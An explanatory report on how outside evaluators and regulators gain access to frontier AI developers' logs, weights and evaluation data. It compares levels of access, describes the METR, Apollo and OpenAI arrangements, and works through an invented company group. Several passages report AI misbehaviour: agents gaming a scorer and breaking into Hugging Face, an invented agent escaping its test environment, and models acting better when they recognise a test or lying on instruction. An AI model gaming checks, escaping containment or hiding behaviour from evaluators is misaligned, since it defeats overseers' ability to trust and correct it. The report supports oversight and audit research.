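# How outside auditors and regulators get logs, model weights and evaluation data from frontier AI developers

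## What outsiders ask to see, and who holds it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Statutes add their own thresholds of computing power and revenue. Around the release of a model, these companies usually publish a safety report describing the tests they ran and explaining why they judged the risks acceptable. The company chose most of those tests, ran many of them itself and decided what to publish. Outsiders who want to check the results need records that the developer keeps private, or that are held by a related company or a firm it hired.

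Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. But they point out that readers can rarely learn from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose giving independent experts deep and secure access to non-public material and having them publish their conclusions.

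METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Nearly every arrangement for outside access allows some redaction, which means removing passages from a document before passing it on or publishing it.

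Practitioners grade access to a model by depth. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internals, such as word probabilities, and white-box access covers everything inside the model. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including code, training data, documents, internal test results and staff. The records outsiders most often need are logs, weights and evaluation data.

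### Logs

Logs are stored records of what a model, its users, its operators or its monitoring systems did. Examples include a user's conversation with a chatbot about a chemical synthesis, the commands that an AI agent (a model that works through software tools over many steps) ran on a server, and the reasoning the agent wrote out along the way, called its "chain of thought". Logs also include monitoring alerts, which record that an automatic filter flagged something and ideally note what the staff did next. Training-run records hold the data, settings and rewards that shaped a model.

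The best public example of outsiders reading logs followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning.

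The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning was more useful than these counts, which OpenAI could have published in a press release. Many of the agents had tasks with no valid solution and were trying to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, so better protection for the answer key would have left the main cause in place. They could also see agents recognise that the attack was outside their task and join it anyway.

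Logs on this scale are hard to read. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators had to hand much of the reading to other AI agents, which used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and they expect that some errors remain. Outsiders who ask for logs therefore often need the means to search them as well.

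The logs of an incident also don't show how the model came to behave that way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether specific runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) reinforced the misbehaviour. Answering this requires records of those training runs, and the question was outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

A leak would harm different people depending on the type of log. User conversations contain medical worries, legal trouble and other companies' source code. Agent transcripts can contain working attack methods and passwords still in use. Raw reasoning is commercially valuable because a competitor could train a model on it. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR print only thirty verbatim snippets.

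In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk staff. This is the closest arrangement so far, but press accounts differ on whether it includes user data. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data is off limits to them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data only among the things that Anthropic may redact from what METR publishes. CNA's account leaves open whether METR can study misuse from users' conversations themselves, while NDTV's rules it out.

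### Weights and checkpoints

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, so a developer may hold many checkpoints of what the public knows as one model.

If a safety report claims that a model will not help anyone design a pathogen, a reader cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. An evaluator can find out by running the weights with the safeguards removed, and can also compare a checkpoint from before safety training with the one on sale. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and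 Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the defence think tank RUSI.

The Hugging Face investigators could read what the main model in the attack had done, but they could not put it back in a similar situation to see whether it would do something worse, which for many people is the more important question. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on this one internal research model, which OpenAI said it had since deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers.

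A leak of weights is the hardest kind to repair, because nobody can recall a copied file. In February 2023 Meta distributed its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to inadequate protection and to human and technical errors. Developers have reason to remember the case because the leak came from access granted for research.

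For most tests, an evaluator can run the model on the developer's own machines without taking a copy of the weights.

### Evaluation data

Evaluation data are the test questions, transcripts, scores and settings a developer uses to draw conclusions about a model. An outsider can use them to repeat a test, or at least to judge whether it measured what the developer claims. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, repeating a test may require the exact prompts, the scoring rubric and a near-identical version of the model. People who repeat tests often find mistakes in the original set-up, scores that change substantially with small changes in wording, or a biased scoring method. Any of these problems could mean that a model reported as just below a danger threshold is actually above it.

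ExploitGym, for example, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Someone who saw only a score of 60 per cent would think it middling, although it is close to the most a solver could achieve using only the intended flaws. Access to the tasks and transcripts lets an outsider interpret the score correctly.

Evaluation data can also cover unreleased models. METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 with internal data from Anthropic. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* gives METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do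 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could not have based this estimate on a safety report about a single released model.

McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. His reason was that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Leaks can also make tests less reliable, because questions that reach the open internet tend to end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect only memory. Leaked transcripts of tests on weapons or hacking are worse, because the successful ones contain the answers.

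### Where the right to look comes from

Four sorts of outsider appear in what follows, and the useful difference between them is why the developer has to show them anything.

An external evaluator tests a model or a safeguard, without necessarily certifying the company, and usually gets access because the developer agrees to it. METR's terms at OpenAI are typical. OpenAI set the dates, and the two agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published text, though METR could signal important cuts in a summary statement. METR took no payment. Its investigators could ask for more datasets, and got several, but could not pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves. An embedded evaluator, such as the METR team at Anthropic, has staff working inside the developer on its systems for a period. This access is much deeper but still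 depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but it still chooses the evaluators, and experts have told Reuters that this worries them.

An external auditor checks the developer's safety claims or its legal compliance against a stated standard. The auditor's right to see records comes from its contract with the developer. Even where a statute requires the developer to hire an auditor, the contract strongly affects what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues found that developers currently share non-public material with assessors mostly under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

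A regulator can demand information without the developer's consent because a statute gives it that power, though only over the subjects and territory the statute covers. Some public bodies that test models are not regulators in this sense. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for instance, has worked through voluntary testing agreements with developers, so it belongs with the evaluators in terms of how it gets access.

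A court can order the parties to a case, and sometimes third parties, to produce records relevant to the dispute, including material that no AI statute mentions. It can do this only after someone sues or prosecutes.

### An invented group of companies

So far "the developer" has meant a single company with a single set of files. Real corporate groups are more complicated. Ostrel, an invented group, is the example from here on.

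The parent company, Ostrel Group, owns Ostrel Labs, the US laboratory that trains the model; Ostrel Ireland, which sells the model in the EU; and Ostrel Cloud, which runs the data centres. These four are affiliates, meaning that one controls another or that all are under common control. Fennick Testing is an independent contractor that tests the model for Ostrel Labs.

| Company | Records it holds | What a request to it alone would miss |
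|---|---|---|
| Ostrel Group | Board minutes, budgets, the final decision to release | Transcripts, weights, test results in detail |
| Ostrel Labs | Training-run records, keys to the weights, agent transcripts, internal evaluation data | EU customers' conversations, server records, Fennick's working notes |
| Ostrel Ireland | EU contracts, user conversations and complaints, the documentation that Labs sent | Unreleased models, training records, most internal tests |
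| Ostrel Cloud | Encrypted copies of the weights, backups, records of who used which machine and when | What a given run was for, and what anyone concluded from it |
| Fennick Testing | Its own test questions, transcripts, scores and drafts | Every test that it did not run |

Suppose an Ostrel agent gets out of its test environment in March and copies files to an outside website. Ostrel releases the model in May. An EU regulator wants to know who knew about the escape before the release, so it writes to Ostrel Ireland, the company that sells the model in Europe. Ostrel Ireland sends its documentation and a folder of customer complaints. The records are genuine, but they contain nothing about March because Ostrel Ireland received the model in April.

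Ostrel Labs holds the agent's transcripts. If part of a transcript is missing, Ostrel Cloud's network records may still include the connection to the outside website. Fennick saw something similar in its own tests and described it in a first draft, but Ostrel Labs has only the shorter final version. Ostrel Group holds the minutes of the meeting where the release was approved. Ostrel Ireland's status as an affiliate does not determine whether the law treats it as controlling any of these files.

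Some records are held outside the group. In the real case of July 2026, METR and OpenAI found that agents had passed files to one another through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's message-board data could not have been complete. Outside records can also corroborate inside ones. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts are consistent with that date.

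Contractors also matter because every copy they hold is another that could leak. Hurel and colleagues cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone, containing guidance on which websites to mine for fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

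Ostrel Ireland's reply was thin, but not in bad faith. Obstruction means refusing, delaying, falsifying, destroying or hiding material that an auditor or authority is entitled to see. The regulator cannot tell from the reply alone whether it is being obstructed, so it would do well to ask Ostrel Ireland for a list of which company holds each class of record before asking for the records themselves.

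## Deciding how much access an audit question needs

Suppose Ostrel Labs says that its new model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent, and an auditor wants to check. Asking for everything would be a mistake, because most of the company's files have no bearing on nerve agents and the company will most strongly resist sharing its most valuable material.

The auditor does better to work backwards from the claim, starting with what would show it to be false. Here, that would be usable instructions obtained from a version of the model that a determined person could get hold of. A test that could produce them is to question the model with its refusals and filters removed, perhaps after retraining it slightly to recover what its safety training suppressed. The auditor then lists the access, number of queries, computing power and weeks of work that this test requires, leaving out anything that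 could not change the result.

Laws often specify what an audit must measure but not what access the auditor gets. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules specify which rates the auditor must compute for each race and sex, but not how the auditor gets access to the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains why the auditor may need to run the tool. The rules give preference to records of real applicants and forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race. If too few applicants stated their race, the auditor has to create test applicants and run the tool on them.

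Cen and Alur think that in nearly all audits, the auditor must at least be able to choose inputs and see what the trained model does with them. An auditor can't work out how the finished model behaves from the training data alone, because the same data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the learning algorithm. The training procedure alone isn't enough either, nor is the model's architecture without its weights.

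They still see uses for the other material. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who read the formula could have questioned that weighting much earlier, but probably could not have found it by scrolling through a feed.

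### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) matches each kind of access to the tests it makes possible, and most later work uses the paper's vocabulary.

With black-box access, an auditor can run sets of test questions, write attack prompts by hand, or have a program search for them by trial and error. The auditor can also develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method.

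Grey-box access usually adds the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, which greatly reduces the sampling an auditor needs. If a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a thousand tries will probably not produce it, but an auditor with the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. Automatic attacks can also use the probabilities to measure whether they are getting closer to producing the answer.

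White-box access lets an auditor see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The auditor can use gradients to search for attacks much more efficiently than by guessing. The auditor can also study what the activations represent, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning matters for the nerve-agent question because safety training often leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards.

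An auditor who can run any process on the model but can't copy it can still do every white-box test on the list. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The developer can provide it through a remote interface or in a secure room on its premises.

Outside-the-box access lets auditors review the developer's methods, search the training data, and design tests that cover what internal tests missed. Even with the complete weights, an auditor would not know which tests the developer ran and then dropped.

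Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access and reserve white-box for cases where the evaluator can also redefine what the training rewards. They also treat the model's raw scores for each possible next word as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues include them in a level they describe as black-box. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" may therefore leave out an operation the auditor needs, so it is safer to list the permitted operations in the agreement.

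### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If an auditor finds no bad outputs, that shows only that the inputs tested didn't cause one, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

They give the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect examples in which it did or didn't. With access to the activations, the auditor could train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier couldn't tell, that would be better evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

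Casper and colleagues add that black-box testing makes it hard to examine a model separately from the filters around it, and that a developer who learns the test questions can fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also concede that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones, and that the methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. Their paper, a survey of techniques, makes a good case that white-box auditors can do more, but doesn't measure how much more they find.

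A 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to measuring this. It was an auditing game, in which teams try to find an objective hidden in a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team limited to querying the model did not.

This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which made the difference. That matters to a developer negotiating over access, which might give up one and keep the other. One game also can't show how often a black-box team would fail. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim that points to a smaller gap, with white-box detectors of deception beating black-box ones only weakly.

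### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps an audit, and what else might achieve the same result. In place of an auditor, they used a "probe", a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit from labelled examples. They varied how much of the audited model the probe received, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had, as a measure of computing power. Access started with the model's final output and moved inwards through its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

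**Fairness.** The probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The quantity is the absolute difference between two averages:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and A marks the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, penalising some for a large gap and rewarding others for one. The probe used 4 to 100 queries per estimate and had 500 to 200,000 parameters.

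More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has nearly all the information about it.

In the manipulation task, the developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more classifiers for this task. To make the substitution hard to detect, they replaced each query with a nearby one on which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

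A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or whether it had one query per model or 1,400. Adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With full access, the result was roughly 0.7, averaged over large and small budgets, so the fraud was detectable but not easy to detect. Extra queries helped little after about 100 per model.

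I would expect auditors to find this the most uncomfortable of the three results.

 A developer willing to swap responses could pass a purely black-box audit, and no number of extra queries of this kind would expose it.

**Lies.** The last task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are parameters in billions). The researchers took transcripts from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers trained the probe on 100 to 3,000 transcripts, giving it the question and the reply but not the instruction.

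Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its AUROC by at most 0.035.

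Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone. Its score on Mistral also kept improving with access to deeper layers, though more transcripts could make up for missing layers on that model. A regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma would have required too little access for Mistral.

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie, in which a model denies knowing something when the user states a harmful purpose, picks a different answer under similar pressure, or claims the opposite of its usual description of itself. With all the layers and data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the lies about changed answers, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Adding transcripts often made these scores slightly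 worse, as did adding layers for some kinds of lie, probably because the probe had learned the peculiarities of the lies in its training set.

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and were far simpler than the frontier models a real audit would examine. The researchers also knew which replies were lies and could train the probe on them, but an auditor examining a new model wouldn't have those labels. A better method might get more out of the same access, so the scores are a lower bound on what auditors could achieve. Access in these experiments stopped at the activations, so the study didn't test fine-tuning a model, following its gradients or reading its training data, which include some of the tools that Casper and colleagues value most.

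Even so, the results make it hard to defend a single answer, for all audits, to whether black-box access is enough. Querying a model is enough to answer a question about its average outputs, but not one about something that leaves no trace in them. For questions between these two extremes, a little internal access can help a lot.

Charnock and colleagues think that different kinds of access mostly can't substitute for one another. For example, they expect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, to be very hard to find by querying, even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. But Goyal and colleagues found that substitution works for some tasks and models. A developer who offers more queries instead of activations should therefore be able to show that the substitution works for the specific audit question.

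### Models that recognise a test

Recent models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with Brundage's institute AVERI, bases its case for white-box access on this problem. If a deceptive model can tell a test from real use, a clean result on a black-box test may mean very little.

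The best evidence comes from a project that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers deleted the passages of written reasoning in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, the results show a causal effect, and it is large enough to change a judgement about a model's safety.

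An evaluator may need access to a model's activations as well as its written reasoning, because a model may register that it is being tested without writing so. When Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview, it found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model wrote out.

Apollo Research concludes from this that evaluators who study deception and loss of control need at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and the activations. If a developer can suppress test awareness inside the model, as Anthropic can, outside evaluators should get an equivalent capability. Apollo also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that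 the outsiders don't need it. An auditor can use this rule to list the access to request, since it replaces an abstract argument about depth with a factual question about what the internal team used.

Apollo tests models for deception and would receive the access it recommends, so its conclusions deserve some caution. Its two findings support different requests. An evaluator can edit a model's reasoning without seeing its weights or activations, so the o3 experiment justifies only a special interface. Only the Mythos result supports a request for access to activations, and Goyal and colleagues' tests of probes on unfamiliar lies give reason for caution about relying on them. Apollo is probably right that a model finds it harder to hide something in its activations than in its words. But an auditor also needs a detector that works on kinds of deception nobody has labelled yet, which access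 alone doesn't provide.

### The developers' case for less

Developers resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. Researchers have already worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities that its interface returned. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can be enough to extract training data or train a copycat model. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses could also ask it for help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

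Access also takes up the developer's staff time. Someone has to set it up, supervise it and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release. If the evaluation takes a month, the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators will have tested the wrong version.

Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, claiming that checking inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues later found something close to it for a fairness audit, although they varied access to hidden layers, not code. The claim fails as a general rule because the predictions alone could not reveal the answer to the manipulation task.

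Casper and colleagues respond to the worry about leaks by pointing out that developers already trust their own staff with the same secrets, and that rivals regularly try to hire those people. They think auditors under comparable duties need not be a greater danger. That seems right for know-how but is less reassuring for weights, which a single careless or hostile person could leak. The developers' worries are good reasons to keep the weights on their own machines and to cut from the list whatever the question doesn't need, but much weaker reasons to refuse a test that nothing else can replace.

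### Two scales of access and assurance

The EU's Code of Practice says that external evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues used public information to interpret these phrases as three access levels, and they expect their interpretation to change.

Access Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can query checkpoints from different points in training and a version without refusal training. They can see the chain of thought and switch the safety filters on and off. The developer also tells them the standing instructions it gives the model, the dangerous topics in the training data and how well its filters perform. Evaluators get at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and they consider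 it the minimum the Code allows.

At Access Level 2, evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, see word probabilities and the filters' responses, and control how the model selects words. The developer also describes its internal test methods in detail. This level is for models with a significant jump in ability, and Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible for today's developers.

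Access Level 3 adds activations, gradients and direct inspection of the filters. Evaluators receive a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal reports and transcripts, and they have more than 20 business days to work. This level might suit a model so much more capable than earlier models that the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

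The length of access also matters, because designing and debugging a new test takes time. A week of white-box access may be less useful than a month of black-box access. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a whole company and how much that confidence depends on trusting the company's own statements. An accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about its developer. For example, the flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not, or the developer may relax a filter the day after the test.

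| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, raw word scores, switchable filters, some documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, incident and decision records, interviews across teams | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
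| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

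Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The two scales are easy to confuse, but an evaluator can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an evaluator could have access to every activation of one Ostrel model without knowing that Ostrel Labs was training another. If the question is whether the company is hiding a model, records of computing use will help more than access to the internals of the model it chose to show.

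### Four questions and the least access that can answer them

The method gives quite different lists when applied to four questions that might all appear in one audit of Ostrel. For the nerve-agent question, auditors who fail to get instructions can report only that they failed with a certain amount of skill and time, so the list has to include enough of both to make the failure informative.

| Audit question | Evidence that would bear on it | Least access | What else the auditor needs |
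|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model score male and female job applicants differently? | A gap between the two groups' average scores | Black-box: queries to the model as sold, with high limits | Many test applicants and the computing power to analyse the results; activations would add little |
| Could the model help an amateur make a nerve agent if its safeguards failed? | Usable instructions from a version without safeguards | Queries to a version without refusal training or filters, plus fine-tuning on the developer's machines | At least 20 business days, and a chemist to judge the answers |
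| Does the model behave well only because it recognises tests? | Worse behaviour once the signs of test awareness are gone | Raw chain of thought, the ability to edit it, and activations for awareness that the model doesn't write out | Detectors that also work on kinds of deception outside their training examples |
| Did anyone at Ostrel know about the March escape before the May release? | A dated alert, message or minute that mentions it | Outside-the-box: monitoring alerts and agent transcripts from Ostrel Labs, release minutes from Ostrel Group | Interviews with the staff who handled the alerts; no access to the model |

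## Obtaining access by agreement with the developer

Unless a law or a court compels the company to give auditors access, the company has to agree to it. The agreement has to settle what the auditors may examine, which records and staff they can reach, how long they stay, who pays them, what they can publish and what happens when the two sides disagree.

In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its first work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". METR wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access, but did not yet have any. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. Such tests have mostly measured what a model could do. An evaluator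 who wants to know how the company monitors its models, or what its staff did after an alert, also needs access to the company.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. Reuters reported that he wanted the evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Days later OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

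The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute AVERI, answered on 18 September with an open letter setting out conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors. They also want evaluators to be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. The prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the first to sign, and more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October.

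The groups behind the letter are not neutral, since they would benefit from these conditions. But their main demand is easy to check, because a company can look up what its own risk staff can open and give the evaluators the same access.

In late September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document whose four safety measures include independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories left open how the reviews should work, as Reuters pointed out. A company could therefore claim that a two-day visit met its commitment.

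### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilots

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters, the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

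Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and also gives evaluators access like an employee's. Only METR is in this tier so far. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or publish.

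OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Main access | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Six staff; no veto for Anthropic; METR can publicly question redactions |
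| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reasoning traces, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
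| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise in models during training | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

### Scope

The agreements differ most in how they define the evaluator's task. Anthropic treats METR roughly as a colleague of its risk staff, while OpenAI gives each evaluator a question to answer.

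Apollo will assess four claims, which the blogger thezvi quotes from the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim affects how much confidence the others deserve, because a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its reasoning.

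Defining the task as a question also lets the developer leave topics out. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's pilot is narrower. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on another assessment of monitoring, but not yet on what it will cover. As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which many people would expect an outside evaluator to do first.

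The wording of the agreement affects what an evaluator can see. Suppose the invented company Ostrel Labs hired an evaluator to judge the quality of its alignment tests. The evaluator would have no right to the transcript of the agent that escaped in March or the minutes of the meeting where Ostrel approved the May release. If the agreement instead gave the evaluator the same access as Ostrel's risk staff, the evaluator could investigate the incident as far as those staff could.

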